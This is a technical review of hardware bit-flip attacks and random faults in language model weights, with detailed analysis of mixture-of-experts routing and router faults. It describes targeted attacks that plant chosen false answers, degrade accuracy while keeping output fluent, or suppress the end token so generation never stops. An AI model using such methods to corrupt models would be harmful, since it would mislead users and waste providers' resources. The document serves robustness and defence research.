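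The same study shows that an attacker doesn't always need the weights of the model he attacks. Many vision-language models, which answer questions about images, contain a published language model that their developers have trained further. Wang and colleagues flipped the same bit positions in nine such models without searching again, and needed to know only which language model each one contained. Of the 64 flips chosen by the method that did the most damage to Mistral-7B, 62 or 63 cut accuracy by at least half in the models built on it.

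Yan, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Has the Two-Decade-Old Prophecy Come True?*, claim to have carried out a targeted bit-flip attack in hardware on a 1.5-billion-weight DeepSeek model compressed to 4 bits per weight. They say that Rowhammer flipped a chosen bit in as little as 31.7 seconds and cut accuracy from 73.5% to zero. The attacker needed the weights and an ordinary user account on the machine.

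This is doubtful. They report 464 accesses per second, far too few for Rowhammer, which needs thousands of activations between two refreshes. Their description of the accuracy tests also mentions units of 500 flips, so it's unclear how much damage a single flip did.

### Wrong answers that look normal

Gibberish output reveals the attack, and the operator can then reload clean weights. Some attackers would therefore prefer flips that make answers wrong but keep the text readable. Xu, Peng and colleagues (2025) searched for such flips in *SilentStriker*. They tested five dense models of 3 to 32 billion weights, with 50 flips in INT8 and 100 in a 4-bit floating-point format. They used full copies of the weights and made the flips in software.

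Targeted bit flips cut the accuracy of Llama-3.1-8B in INT8 on grade-school maths problems from 65.7% to 7.6%. The naturalness of its answers, which GPT-4o graded from 0 to 100, fell only from 66 to 63. When asked for the tallest mountain in the world, the damaged model named Mauna Kea in Hawaii. An earlier attack with the same number of flips cut accuracy to zero, but the model's output was gibberish and scored zero for naturalness.

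The naturalness score is lenient, because the researchers told GPT-4o to ignore logic and to give 60 to 80 points even to meaningless text with recognisable phrases. Asked for the boiling point of water, the damaged model replied that it was hoping for "something like 0.7C or 1.2C". A user would notice the problem but might mistake it for an ordinary language-model error. Xu and colleagues tested only dense models and call the effect on mixture-of-experts models an open question.

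Guo, Chakrabarti and Fan (2026), in *TFL*, went further and changed models' answers to two chosen questions, while trying to leave all other answers unchanged. The questions were who was the first US president and which mountain is the highest. This took 3 or 4 flips in Qwen3-8B, 7 in a 14-billion-weight DeepSeek model, and 13 or 14 in Llama-3.1-8B. The attacker needed access to the weights. The number of flips depended on how plausible the false answer was. In Qwen3-8B, one flip was enough to make the model name William Henry Harrison as the first president, but an unrelated Japanese name took eight.

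The researchers describe the effect on other questions as small. That seems right for reading comprehension in all three models and for maths in two of them. However, the INT8 version of the DeepSeek model scored 65% on grade-school maths after the attack, while Xu and colleagues had measured 83.2% for the undamaged model. Scores on general knowledge seem to have fallen more. The INT8 version of Llama-3.1-8B scored 36% after the attack on TriviaQA, a set of factual questions, while Xu and colleagues had measured 74.8% for the undamaged model. The two teams may have run the tests differently, but the gap on TriviaQA is large, and the other two models show smaller gaps in the same direction.

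Guo and colleagues say they also made their flips with Rowhammer, on an older computer with DDR3 memory. They found about 5.5 million cells that could flip, split almost evenly between 0-to-1 and 1-to-0 flips, but they report no separate results for the hardware attack. The computer had 8 gigabytes of memory and Qwen3-8B takes about 16 in BF16, so at most part of that model could have been in memory at once. GPUHammer reports accuracy after real flips in GPU memory, but for image classifiers.

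### Answers that don't stop

An attacker can also leave the answers mostly intact but make them take more computation to generate. A language model stops when it generates a special end token or when the software cuts it off at a length limit. In *BitHydra*, Yan, Li and colleagues (2026) made models almost never produce the end token, so nearly every answer ran to the limit. They tested ten models, mainly in INT8, on 100 ordinary prompts with a limit of 2,048 tokens.

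| Model | Weights | Flips | Average length before | Average length after | Prompts reaching the limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen | 1.5B | 1 | 1,117 | 2,048 | 100% |
| Qwen1.5 | 1.8B | 1 | 206 | 2,009 | 98% |
| Qwen1.5 | 4B | 2 | 254 | 1,991 | 97% |
| Samantha | 7B | 3 | 243 | 1,944 | 93% |
| Vicuna | 7B | 2 | 215 | 1,874 | 90% |
| Mistral | 7B | 2 | 250 | 2,033 | 99% |
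| Llama-3 | 8B | 1 | 260 | 2,048 | 100% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama | 8B | 4 | 384 | 2,034 | 99% |
| Qwen2.5 | 14B | 1 | 265 | 2,013 | 98% |
| DeepSeek-V2-Lite | 16B | 2 | 385 | 2,011 | 98% |

Across the ten models, the average answer grew from 358 tokens to 2,000, so the provider does more than five times as much work for the same requests. Earlier attacks of this kind used special prompts, which lengthened only the attacker's own answers, which he had to pay for. A flipped bit affects every user until someone reloads the weights.

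The attack works on the last step of the model. To choose the next token, the model gives every token in its vocabulary a score by multiplying the current vector by that token's row in an output matrix. The softmax then turns the scores into probabilities. The BitHydra flips change only the row for the end token, which lowers its score. All the other scores stay the same. For any two other tokens i and j with scores s, the ratio of their probabilities is

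$$\frac{P(i)}{P(j)} = \frac{e^{s_i}}{e^{s_j}}$$

The end token's score doesn't appear in this formula, so the relative probabilities of ordinary words don't change and the text stays grammatical. It soon stops making sense, though, because the model has to keep generating text after it has answered. When asked for the capital of France, Llama-3-8B answered Paris and went on describing the city. Models often repeated the same phrases, and some revealed the operator's hidden instructions.

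Yan, Li and colleagues limited their flips to one row because their first attempts, which allowed flips anywhere in the model, often broke it. In many cases the output became NaN after a few flips, and in others it turned into garbled symbols. They attribute this to normalisation and the softmax exponentials magnifying an error in an early layer.

The attacker needs the model's weights but doesn't need to know what users will ask. A search using only four prompts found Llama-3-8B's bit, and flipping it worked on all 100 test prompts, though the study made no flips in hardware. Raising the temperature to 1.0, which makes a model choose less likely tokens more often, reduced the share of Llama-3-8B's answers that hit the limit from 100% to 71%. Limiting each weight to its layer's original range helped in only one of three models, probably because a flip in an INT8 weight hardly ever leaves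 that range.

In DeepSeek-V2-Lite, a mixture-of-experts model, two bit flips in the output matrix made 98% of answers run to the length limit. Every token uses this matrix, whichever experts the router selects, so routing gives no protection here and mixture-of-experts models share this weakness with dense models.

### What quantisation changes

Quantisation, which stores weights in a smaller format such as INT8, makes random flips less dangerous. Hong and colleagues found that storing weights in low precision cut the share of vulnerable weights in a small handwritten-digit classifier from about 50% to between 1% and 2%. Sun and colleagues found much the same for random faults in a language model.

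Targeted flips are harder to rule out. A single flip in an INT8 weight causes a much smaller error than an exponent flip in BF16 can, but that error can still do damage if the weight is important. Studies that attacked the same model in both integer and floating-point formats give mixed results.

| Study | Model | Flips, floating-point | Flips, INT8 | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *SBFA* | Qwen3-8B | 1 (BF16) | 1 | MMLU accuracy at or below 5% |
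| *SBFA* | Gemma3-12B | 1 (BF16) | 5 | MMLU accuracy at or below 4% |
| *TFL* | Qwen3-8B | 3 (BF16) | 4 | two chosen wrong answers |
| *TFL* | Llama-3.1-8B | 14 (BF16) | 13 | two chosen wrong answers |
| *SilentStriker* | Llama-3.1-8B | 40 (4-bit) | 20 | sharp fall in maths accuracy |

Guo, Chakrabarti and Fan report nearly equal flip counts for the two formats in *TFL*, although they write that INT8 models typically need more. In *SBFA*, one flip in the INT8 weights was enough in 11 of 14 tests. The other three tests, on Qwen3-4B and Gemma3-12B, took three to seven flips. Common software leaves small parts of an INT8 model, such as the normalisation weights, in a floating-point format. When the attack could also flip bits in those parts, one flip was enough in all 14 tests.

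Quantisation did reduce the number of bits that could push the model below chance when flipped alone. There were only one or two such bits in nine of the 14 INT8 tests, against at least seven in every BF16 test. This should matter more in practice than the number of flips an attack needs, because a real attacker can flip only bits that happen to lie in vulnerable memory cells. An attacker with two useful bits instead of 40 has a twentieth as many chances of finding one in such a cell.

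The evidence on model size is also divided. Yan, Lu and colleagues flipped 5,000 bits in models of different sizes. Accuracy fell to 4.8% in one with 1.5 billion weights but only to 58.4% in one with 70 billion, and they concluded that larger models are more robust. Guo, Chakrabarti and Fan found no such trend between 1.7 and 14 billion weights. The 14-billion model had 40 bits that could each ruin its MMLU performance, and the 4-billion model had 15. Both findings could hold, because a larger model can withstand more flips overall and still depend critically on a few weights.

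## Faults in expert weights and how many of them routing hides

A token doesn't use a corrupted weight in an expert unless the router selects that expert for it. But the router selects experts again for each new token, so a fault that most tokens avoid can still affect most long requests.

### How soon a request reaches a faulty expert

Suppose a layer has N routed experts, the router selects k of them for each token, and one expert contains a corrupted weight. If the router spreads tokens evenly, it selects the faulty expert for a share k/N of them, so a token misses the fault with probability 1 − k/N. If the router's choices for different tokens are also independent, T tokens all miss it with probability (1 − k/N)^T. The chance that at least one of them uses the faulty expert is

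$$P = 1 - \left(1 - \frac{k}{N}\right)^T$$

Mixtral-8x7B selects 2 of 8 experts for each token, so 25% of tokens use the faulty one. Over 10 tokens, the chance of using it at least once is 1 − 0.75¹⁰, or about 94%. Qwen3-30B-A3B selects 8 of 128, so the chance is 6.25% for a single token but 99.8% over 100 tokens. The token count includes the prompt as well as the answer, because the router chooses experts for every token the model reads.

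| Model | Experts used per token | Chance for 1 token | Chance over 10 tokens | Chance over 100 tokens | Tokens needed for 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mixtral-8x7B | 2 of 8 | 25% | 94% | over 99.9% | 11 |
| Phi-3.5-MoE | 2 of 16 | 12.5% | 74% | over 99.9% | 23 |
| DeepSeek-V2-Lite | 6 of 64 | 9.4% | 63% | over 99.9% | 31 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 8 of 128 | 6.25% | 48% | 99.8% | 47 |
| Qwen3-Coder-Next | 10 of 512 | 2.0% | 18% | 86% | 152 |

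The last column is close to 3N/k in every row. Even in the model with the most experts, a request of 152 tokens, roughly a paragraph of text, has a 95% chance of using the faulty expert.

If M corrupted weights lie in M different experts, the probability that a token is routed to none of those experts is roughly (1 − k/N)^M. Ten such faults in Mixtral would directly affect about 94% of tokens, and 47 in Qwen3-30B-A3B would affect about 95%. Routing therefore offers little protection against an attack that leaves dozens of harmful flips in the experts.

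### Real routers favour some experts

Routers don't spread tokens evenly across experts. *MoE-Compression* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reports how often Moonlight, a model with 26 mixture layers of 64 experts each, selected each expert on grade-school maths problems. Moonlight uses 6 experts per layer for each token, so even routing would send 9.4% of tokens to each expert. Instead, about ten experts ran more than 35,000 times each, some ran fewer than 10,000 times, and in certain layers a few never ran. On harder maths problems, more experts were busy, but the load was still uneven.

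Using the faulty expert's own activation frequency instead of k/N in the formula accounts for this. A fault in a frequently used expert behaves much as it would in a dense model. An expert activated for 0.1% of tokens would go unused in 61% of 500-token requests. But a memory fault lasts until someone reloads the weights, so a server that handled a thousand such requests would still use that expert about 500 times.

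Uneven routing lowers the chance that a fault in a random expert affects a request at all, but it doesn't change the average share of tokens affected. Every token uses exactly k of a layer's N experts, so the experts' selection frequencies always average k/N. Suppose Qwen3-30B-A3B used only half of a layer's 128 experts for some kind of text and spread the tokens evenly over them. A fault in a random expert would still affect 6.25% of tokens on average, but the chance that it affected at least one of 100 tokens would be about 50%, instead of 99.8% with even routing over all 128.

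The tokens of one request also resemble each other. If the router keeps sending tokens from a long piece of code to the same few experts, the choices aren't independent, and the request may never use most of the other experts. The formula therefore tends to overstate how quickly one request reaches a random fault.

### What one damaged token does to the rest

A faulty expert can affect tokens that aren't routed to it. Attention passes information from earlier tokens to later ones, so one damaged token in the prompt can affect every token after it, including the last prompt token, from which the model generates the start of its answer.

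The harm depends on the size of the error. In BF16, an inflated weight can cause an overflow that ends in NaN. Attention uses a softmax to give each earlier token a share, and one NaN score makes every share NaN, so everything after the damaged token is lost. In that case, the formula gives the chance that the request fails.

If the values stay finite, normalisation shrinks the damaged token's vector back to a standard size. The vector then affects the other tokens much like one nonsense word in the text, which often barely changes the model's output.

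An experiment on a dense model supports this. In *Not All Errors Are Equal*, Huang, Di and Li (2026) caused computation faults in Phi-3.5-mini, a model with 3.8 billion weights, while it answered school science questions from the ARC test. A computation fault starts in one token, as a fault in a rarely used expert does. When faults struck during generation of the first answer token, the model scored 78.46% with no solved examples in the prompt and 81.76% with ten, although its score without faults hardly changed. They report that extra examples helped even more when the faults struck while the model was reading the prompt.

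A longer prompt therefore makes a request more likely to use the faulty expert, but it also gives the model more undamaged text to work from.

### The parts that every token uses

Routing does not protect the attention layers, the routers, the tables that turn tokens into vectors and back, or any shared experts, because every token uses them, as in a dense model. These parts are a small share of the model, though, so only about one in 29 random flips lands in them in Mixtral, and about one in 20 in Qwen3-30B-A3B.

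GPU memory also holds the model's working data, including the KV cache. For each token, this cache stores two vectors in each attention layer, a key and a value, so that the model needn't recompute them for the next token. Huang and colleagues flipped bits directly in the caches of three dense models, which lowered their ARC accuracy by between 0.23 and 0.78 percentage points. The damage varied greatly by layer. In Phi-3.5-mini, accuracy was 82.50% with faults in layer 8 and 73.33% with faults in layer 9. A mixture-of-experts model has the same kind of cache and reads it for every later token, whichever experts the router selects.

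The chance that a given token uses a randomly chosen weight is the model's active share, which is 28% for Mixtral and 11% for Qwen3-30B-A3B, compared with 100% for a dense model. But a mixture takes up more memory than a dense model that uses the same number of weights per token, and random faults occur in proportion to memory, so a token would use about as many faulty weights in either model. If one weight in a billion were faulty, Mixtral would have about 47 faulty weights, and each token would use about 13 of them, the same number as in a dense model of 12.9 billion weights.

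Over a long request, Mixtral uses nearly all its experts and so is exposed to nearly all 47 faults, while the dense model has only 13. Routing therefore protects a mixture compared with a dense model of the same total size, but not compared with one that does the same amount of computation per token.

### Random faults in a mixture merged from existing models

Two groups have measured how random faults affect a mixture-of-experts model and a related dense model, and their results partly conflict. One comparison comes from a study by Sun and colleagues, in which 13 million random faults cut performance by 2.28% on average. It compared Llama-3.2-3B, a dense model, with a mixture that has 18.4 billion weights and uses two of the eight experts in each layer for each token.

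The tests of both models covered two sets of multiple-choice questions, German-to-English translation, and questions about a passage of text. The mixture-of-experts model lost slightly more performance than the dense model on multiple choice and less on the two tasks that require writing. The differences appear in a chart, without exact figures.

Their explanation is that when the model reads the prompt, about a quarter of the tokens go through the faulty expert. The errors spread to the other tokens and reach the routers in later layers, which may then select different experts. On a multiple-choice question, the model generates no text after reading the prompt, because the software only compares its scores for the possible answers. In a writing task, the model goes on to generate many tokens, most of which don't use the faulty expert, whereas a dense model uses the corrupted weight for every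 token.

The second half of this explanation is plausible. The dense models in the study lost an average of 3.2% on writing tasks and 1.65% on multiple choice, because one wrong token can cause errors in the tokens after it. An architecture that keeps most new tokens away from the fault should help most in writing tasks.

The first half explains why routing doesn't help on multiple choice, since any prompt longer than about 11 tokens will probably use the faulty expert. But it doesn't fully explain why the mixture did worse than the dense model. For that, the changed choices of experts must do extra harm. Sun and colleagues found in a separate test that faults in the routers alone change some translations, but they didn't measure how much of the multiple-choice loss came from changed choices.

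The mixture was probably built by merging existing models, which weakens this part of the explanation. PromptLayer's *Llama-3.2-8X3B-MOE-Dark-Champion-Instruct-uncensored-abliterated-18.4B-GGUF*, a third-party summary, describes the model as a combination of eight Llama-3.2 3B models. Its maker, the Hugging Face user DavidAU, also published *Llama-3.2-4X3B-MOE-Ultra-Instruct-10B*, a smaller model of the same kind whose page is tagged "mergekit" and "Merge".

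MergeKit is a tool that can assemble a mixture-of-experts model from existing models. According to its documentation, it takes the attention and normalisation weights from one base model and uses the feed-forward networks of the others as experts. The result can work without further training.

The number of weights fits this method. The mixture has 18.4 billion weights, while eight complete models of 3.21 billion each would have 25.7 billion. If the eight share everything except their feed-forward networks, then A + E = 3.21 billion and A + 8E = 18.4 billion, where A is the shared part and E is one model's feed-forward weights. This gives about 2.2 billion for E and 1.0 billion for A, so the mixture uses A + 2E, or about 5.4 billion weights, per token.

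The developers of Mixtral and Qwen3 trained the experts and the router together, but in a merged model the merging tool sets the router's weights. Hugging Face's *Create Mixtures of Experts with MergeKit* describes three ways to set them. The first uses random weights, which may select the same experts every time. The second uses the raw embeddings of the input tokens and applies the same transformation in every layer. The third uses the model's internal representations of example prompts that the model's maker writes for each expert.

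The eight experts are presumably versions of one model with different further training, so they should be more alike than experts that specialised during joint training. Selecting the wrong one should therefore do little harm, which makes changes in expert selection a less convincing explanation for the extra loss on multiple choice. A wrong choice could do more harm in a mixture with specialised experts, so the study is weak evidence, in either direction, about models like Mixtral and Qwen3.

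### Random faults in a mixture trained as one

Huang and colleagues compared Phi-3.5-MoE, which Microsoft trained as a mixture, with the dense Phi-3.5-mini. They ran both models in FP16, ten times per question, and flipped one random bit in each run. The table gives the loss in accuracy, in percentage points, on ARC and on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions. "Prompt" means the fault was active while the model read the prompt, and "first token" means it occurred while the model processed only the last prompt token to generate the start of its answer.

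| Fault | Stage | Test | Phi-3.5-mini (dense) | Phi-3.5-MoE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memory | Prompt | ARC | 1.38 | 0.66 |
| Memory | Prompt | BoolQ | 2.33 | 1.50 |
| Memory | First token | ARC | 0.86 | 0.42 |
| Memory | First token | BoolQ | 0.89 | 0.79 |
| Computation | Prompt | ARC | 1.12 | 1.30 |
| Computation | Prompt | BoolQ | 1.29 | 2.06 |
| Computation | First token | ARC | 3.44 | 2.59 |
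| Computation | First token | BoolQ | 4.65 | 3.87 |

Under memory faults, the mixture lost less in all four tests, though the margins varied widely. Computation faults gave no clear pattern, as one would expect, because routing can't hide a fault in a calculation the model is carrying out.

Huang and colleagues attribute the memory results to the share of experts that ran, only 20–30% on these two tests. A single token uses 2 of 16 experts, or 12.5%, so the 20–30% figure probably covers all the tokens in a question. With even routing, a prompt of a hundred tokens would use all 16 experts. If only three to five ran, Phi-3.5-MoE's routing must be very uneven on these questions, and most faults in its experts never affected the answer.

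Even so, the mixture did worse than expected. If routing hid 70–80% of the faults and the rest were as harmful as in the dense model, the mixture's loss would be 20–30% of the dense model's. In the prompt tests, it was 48% on ARC and 64% on BoolQ. The first-token tests are a stricter check because the model processes only one token, which should miss a faulty expert seven times in eight. In those tests, the loss on BoolQ was still 89% of the dense model's.

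One possible reason is that the attention weights received far more than their share of the flips. Only about 4% of Phi-3.5-MoE's weights, including the attention weights, are outside its routed experts. But Huang and colleagues describe picking a location within a submodule of a random layer, and this would have happened if their software chose the submodule first.

Chance may also explain part of the difference between the two models, because the averages combine many harmless flips with a few very harmful ones. In the dense model, a computation fault in the top exponent bit during the prompt cut accuracy on BoolQ from 84.00% to 62.79%, a loss of 21.2 points. One random flip in 16 hits that bit, so these faults alone would produce an average loss of about 1.33 points, close to the 1.29 in the table. Nearly all the loss may therefore come from one bit position, in which case the difference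 between the models depends on a small share of the runs. Huang and colleagues give no error margins for the comparison.

They also report that a single fault in the router can change which experts run and severely reduce accuracy. They consider random faults there rare because the router has less than 0.1% of the weights.

### Why the two comparisons disagree on multiple choice

The disagreement may be smaller than it looks. Sun and colleagues injected both memory and computation faults, and they don't specify which their comparison of the mixture and the dense model covers. If it includes computation faults, their multiple-choice result resembles that of Huang and colleagues, who found that the mixture also lost slightly more than the dense model when such faults occurred during the prompt.

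Even if both comparisons are about memory faults, the faults differ. Sun and colleagues flipped two bits in one weight, and two flips are twice as likely as one to include the top exponent bit. They also seem to have used BF16, in which flipping that bit inflates a weight far more than in FP16. A larger error is more likely to ruin the whole request after reaching only one token, even if the other tokens never use the faulty expert. Routing is therefore more likely to hide smaller errors. Single flips are closer to what Rowhammer does when ECC is off, since nearly all of GPUThor's flips were alone in their block.

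The models also differ. One was probably a merge of similar models and uses two of its eight experts for each token. The other was trained as a mixture and uses two of 16, so each expert processes fewer tokens on average, and its routing seems to be concentrated on a few experts.

Both comparisons also set a large mixture against a much smaller dense model. In *Analysis of LLM Vulnerability to GPU Soft Errors*, Chai, Liu and colleagues (2026) flipped bits in the instructions that GPUs execute while running dense models from three families. In each family, the larger model masked more faults than the smaller one. Sun and colleagues found no such trend among five dense Qwen2.5 models with 1.5 to 32 billion weights. If size helps, part of Phi-3.5-MoE's advantage may come from its size rather than from routing.

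Both groups injected one fault per run into each model, so their results don't reflect that larger models suffer more random faults. Phi-3.5-MoE has 11 times as many weights as Phi-3.5-mini, so in the same format it takes up 11 times as much memory and would suffer about 11 times as many random faults over a month. Even if each fault reduced its accuracy by only 48% to 64% as much, as in the prompt tests, its total loss would be about five to seven times the dense model's. This overstates the disadvantage of choosing a mixture, because a dense model as accurate as Phi-3.5-MoE would also need to be larger than Phi-3.5-mini. But the smaller loss per fault doesn't show that a mixture is more reliable in service.

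Only Sun and colleagues give a comparison for writing tasks. Their writing result fits the reasoning about exposure better than their multiple-choice result does, but it comes from the merged model. Huang and colleagues say that other tasks showed a pattern similar to ARC and BoolQ, but they don't give the numbers.

### Which layers' experts matter most

The harm from a faulty expert also depends on its layer. Ma and colleagues tested this in Moonlight by adding random noise to every weight in a chosen expert, with a size of up to 80% of the expert's average weight. They wanted to know how much error a model can tolerate if its developers compress idle experts to move them in and out of GPU memory faster.

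The table gives two scores for answers to maths problems. One counts answers with the right result, and the other counts only those that also follow the format the prompt asked for. The table shows both scores for the largest noise, first with noise in all 64 experts of one layer and then with noise only in the layer's busiest expert.

| Where the noise was | Right result | Right result and format |
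|---|---|---|
| Nowhere | 96% | 86% |
| Layer 1, all experts | 71% | 33% |
| Layer 13, all experts | 65% | 38% |
| Layer 20, all experts | 80% | 61% |
| Layer 26, all experts | 90% | 85% |
| Layer 1, busiest expert | 95% | 79% |
| Layer 13, busiest expert | 94% | 75% |
| Layer 20, busiest expert | 96% | 89% |
| Layer 26, busiest expert | 96% | 96% |

The middle of the model mattered most for getting the right result, followed closely by the first layer. Errors in the last layer did the least harm. Noise in that layer's busiest expert even raised the second score by ten points, which Ma and colleagues attribute to a kind of averaging, though they didn't test this.

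Noise again did the most damage in the middle layer on harder maths problems. In the busiest expert of layer 13, it cut accuracy from 70% to 60%, while the same noise in layer 26 left accuracy at 70%.

Huang and colleagues found a different pattern in dense models. When a computation fault occurred during the first token, accuracy was stable if the fault was in the early or middle layers and fell if it was in the last three or four. The two results are compatible because they involve different kinds of error. Noise throughout a layer distorts its computation on every token, which does the most harm in the layers where the model does most of its reasoning. A single large error can fade as later layers add their own output, but an error in the last few layers has few layers after it to reduce it.

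Within a layer, the most sensitive part was the matrix that shrinks the feed-forward network's wide internal vector back to the normal size. A fault in this matrix in the last layer cut Phi-3.5-mini's accuracy on BoolQ from 84.00% to 76.78%. In a mixture-of-experts model, every expert has such a matrix.

Adding noise to all of an expert's weights is a poor model of an exponent flip, which changes one weight enormously and leaves the rest alone. It is a better guide to random flips in INT8 weights, which change one weight by a limited amount and disturb the expert much less than the noise does. Noise in one expert barely changed the share of correct results, so a random INT8 flip in one expert will usually have no noticeable effect.

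In the closest test to a severe fault, Ma and colleagues replaced all the weights of a single expert in layer 1 with random values. The router rarely selected this expert, and adding noise to it had no effect on the answers. With random weights, the model still wrote an answer, but it was completely wrong. Ma and colleagues don't report how many questions they tried, so this shows only that a rarely used expert can be essential for some requests.

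Errors in several experts added up quickly. Noise in the busiest expert of layer 1 cut accuracy from 96% to 95%, and noise in the six busiest cut it to 90%. Ma and colleagues then added noise to the busiest expert in each of ten consecutive layers. With noise at 50% of the average weight, accuracy fell to 75% for the middle group of layers. At 80%, the model no longer produced valid output, whichever group of layers had the noise, even though only ten of its 1,664 experts were affected.

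## Faults in the router

Unlike a fault in an expert, a fault in the router can change which experts run for any token.

### How one wrong weight changes the selection

Let $W_{ji}$ be the router weight that multiplies the token's number $h_j$ in expert i's score. If a bit flip changes this weight by d, the score changes by

$$\Delta z_i = h_j\, d$$

and the other experts' scores stay the same. The change d is the same for every token, but $h_j$ is not, so one fault can raise an expert's score for one word and lower it for the next.

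A shift in an expert's score changes the selection only if it lifts an expert outside the top k above the one in place k, or drops an expert inside the top k below the one in place k + 1. A shift smaller than the gap between those two scores therefore leaves the selection unchanged. In the toy layer with four experts, expert 4 missed the last place by 0.2. The token's second number was 2, so adding more than 0.1 to expert 4's second weight would bring expert 4 into the top k.

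A fault in an earlier layer can alter the token's whole vector and move all the scores at once, which halves the safe margin. *Coarse-Graining Recursive Expert Computation* (2026) proves that the selection stays the same if every score moves by less than half the gap, because at worst one score falls while its rival rises.

A router weight of 0.02 in FP16 equals 1.28 × 2⁻⁶, so its exponent field holds 9, or 01001. Flipping the top exponent bit gives 11001, or 25, and the weight becomes 1.28 × 2¹⁰, about 1,311. For a token with $h_j$ = 0.1, the expert's score rises by about 131. Unless the other scores are extraordinarily high, that expert ranks first by a wide margin. A lead of 120, for example, makes its share e¹²⁰, or about 10⁵², times as large as the next expert's, so the layer's output is in effect that expert's output alone.

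For a token with $h_j$ = −0.1, the score falls by 131 and the router never selects the faulty expert. If the token would have used that expert, the next one in the ranking takes its place. Otherwise nothing changes, which is the case for three-quarters of Mixtral's tokens if routing is even.

The other bits of the same weight do much less. The table shows what each flip does to the score when $h_j$ = 0.1.

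| Flipped bit | New weight | Change in score |
|---|---|---|
| Top exponent bit | 1,311 | +131 |
| Second exponent bit | 0.00008 | −0.002 |
| Third exponent bit | 0.32 | +0.03 |
| Fourth exponent bit | 0.08 | +0.006 |
| Fifth exponent bit | 0.01 | −0.001 |
| Sign | −0.02 | −0.004 |
| Top mantissa bit | 0.028 | +0.0008 |

In the toy layer, only a flip in the top exponent bit produces a shift large enough to matter, though smaller shifts can still change which expert is chosen for the last place when the scores are very close.

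In BF16, flipping the top exponent bit would turn 0.02 into about 6.8 × 10³⁶, but the effect on the layer would be the same, because one expert would already supply the whole output. An inflated router weight only changes the mixture of ordinary outputs, unlike an inflated expert weight, which puts an enormous number into the token's vector. However, a score too large for the format becomes infinite and makes the softmax return NaN. For this weight, that happens when $h_j$ is above about 50 in either format.

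In some models, a router fault can also make the chosen expert's output larger. *Launch-Bound and Substitutable* (Sakthivel, Wu and colleagues, 2026) compared three mixture-of-experts models and noted that Qwen3-30B-A3B rescales the selected experts' shares to add up to 1, while DeepSeek-V2-Lite and the smaller OLMoE do not. Without rescaling, the shares may add up to only 0.6, for example. If a fault then raised an expert's share from 0.1 to 1, that expert would contribute ten times as much as usual.

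Some routers add a fixed number, called a bias, to each expert's score, so a bit flip in a bias shifts that expert's score by the same amount for every token. A flip that changes a bias from 0.02 to 1,311 makes the router select that expert every time, and one that changes it from −0.02 to −1,311 prevents the router from ever selecting it. Lin and colleagues found that Mixtral-8x7B, Phi-3.5-MoE, DeepSeek-V2-Lite and Qwen3 have no router biases, but OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B does.

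### How small a target the router is

A copy of Mixtral's configuration file on Hugging Face lists token vectors of 4,096 numbers, 8 experts and 32 layers. The routers therefore hold 4,096 × 8 × 32 = 1,048,576 weights, or about one in 44,500 of the model's 46.7 billion. A configuration file for Qwen3-30B-A3B on Hugging Face lists vectors of 2,048 numbers, 128 experts and 48 layers, so its routers hold 12.6 million weights, or about one in 2,400 of the model's total.

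Neither file is the developer's own copy, but the sizes match the estimates from the published total and active parameter counts. Each expert in these models has three matrices, and the number of weights in each matrix is the vector length times the expert's inner width. Mixtral's inner width is 14,336, so its experts hold 32 × 8 × 3 × 4,096 × 14,336 weights, or 45.1 billion. Qwen3's is 768, which gives 29.0 billion.

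By the same arithmetic, Qwen3's routers are a bigger target. For each number in the token's vector, the router has one weight per expert, and each expert has three weights per unit of its inner width. Mixtral therefore has 43,008 expert weights for every router weight, and Qwen3-30B-A3B has 2,304. As designers make experts smaller, the router's share of the model grows.

A random bit flip in a model with 16-bit weights has a 1 in 16 chance of hitting the top exponent bit of a weight. The chance that it hits that bit in a router weight is about 1 in 710,000 for Mixtral and 1 in 39,000 for Qwen3-30B-A3B.

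### What happened when researchers put faults in routers

Sun and colleagues injected faults into only the routers of the eight-expert model they had compared with Llama-3.2-3B. The model translated German into English. The faults changed the selection of experts in 78.6% of the runs, and in 47.4% of those, at least one token of the translation also changed. So about 37% of all runs gave a different translation.

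Translation quality fell only slightly. Sun and colleagues measured it with BLEU and chrF++, two scores of how closely a translation matches a human one. BLEU fell by 2.1% and chrF++ by 1.8%. Many of the changed tokens must have been harmless, such as one suitable word replacing another.

It isn't clear what kind of fault caused this. Sun and colleagues describe two flipped bits in a stored router weight in the text, but label them computation faults in a figure caption for the same test. The difference matters because a computation fault would have changed the score of only one token.

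If these were memory faults, large shifts can't explain most of the changed selections, since two random flips in a 16-bit weight include the top exponent bit only 12.5% of the time. Small shifts probably account for the rest. A 50-token sentence passing through a few dozen layers involves more than a thousand selections, and some will be close. A small change in one expert's share alters the token's vector, which can change a close selection in a later layer. Sun and colleagues don't say how many selections had to differ for a run to count as changed. If one was enough, the 78.6% is unsurprising and is a poor measure of harm.

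A small share of runs may also account for most of the average loss. If the whole loss came from the 12.5% of runs with a flip in the top exponent bit, BLEU would have fallen by about 17% in those runs. Sun and colleagues don't report the router results by bit, so 17% is only an upper estimate of the typical damage from such a flip.

Huang and colleagues, who compared Phi-3.5-MoE with a smaller dense model, claim that one router fault can severely reduce accuracy. They give no figure for such faults, and none of the experiments they describe puts faults in the router alone. In support, they cite Sun and colleagues, who measured a loss of about 2%. The claim could be true of the worst flips, because the average loss can be small even if a few flips cause severe losses. But the published results for random router faults show modest harm, and they come from one model on one task. That model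 was probably a merge, so the same fault could do more damage in a mixture whose experts specialised during training.

### How much a wrong expert costs

Research on compression gives some idea of what happens in mixtures trained as a single model, because compression slightly changes the weights and therefore the router's scores. *CodeQuant* (2026) reports that storing weights and intermediate results in 4 bits changed 24% of the selections in DeepSeek-V2-Lite and 60% in Qwen3-30B-A3B. Sakthivel and colleagues compressed only the weights to 4 bits and found that the router in Qwen3-30B-A3B replaced an average of 0.8 of the eight experts per token, or 10%. The two groups probably counted changes differently, but in both cases many experts had been selected by only a small margin.

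In OLMoE, which uses 8 of 64 experts in each layer, compression to 4 bits replaced 0.53 experts per token. Almost all the changes involved the experts ranked eighth and ninth, and the top few kept their places. To test whether these changes did any harm, Sakthivel and colleagues made the uncompressed model use the compressed model's selections and measured its loss at about 120,000 token positions. This separated the effect of the changed selections from that of the compressed weights.

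| Weights | Selections | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| Original | Original | 2.2767 |
| Original | From the 4-bit model | 2.2790 |
| 4-bit | From the 4-bit model | 2.3633 |

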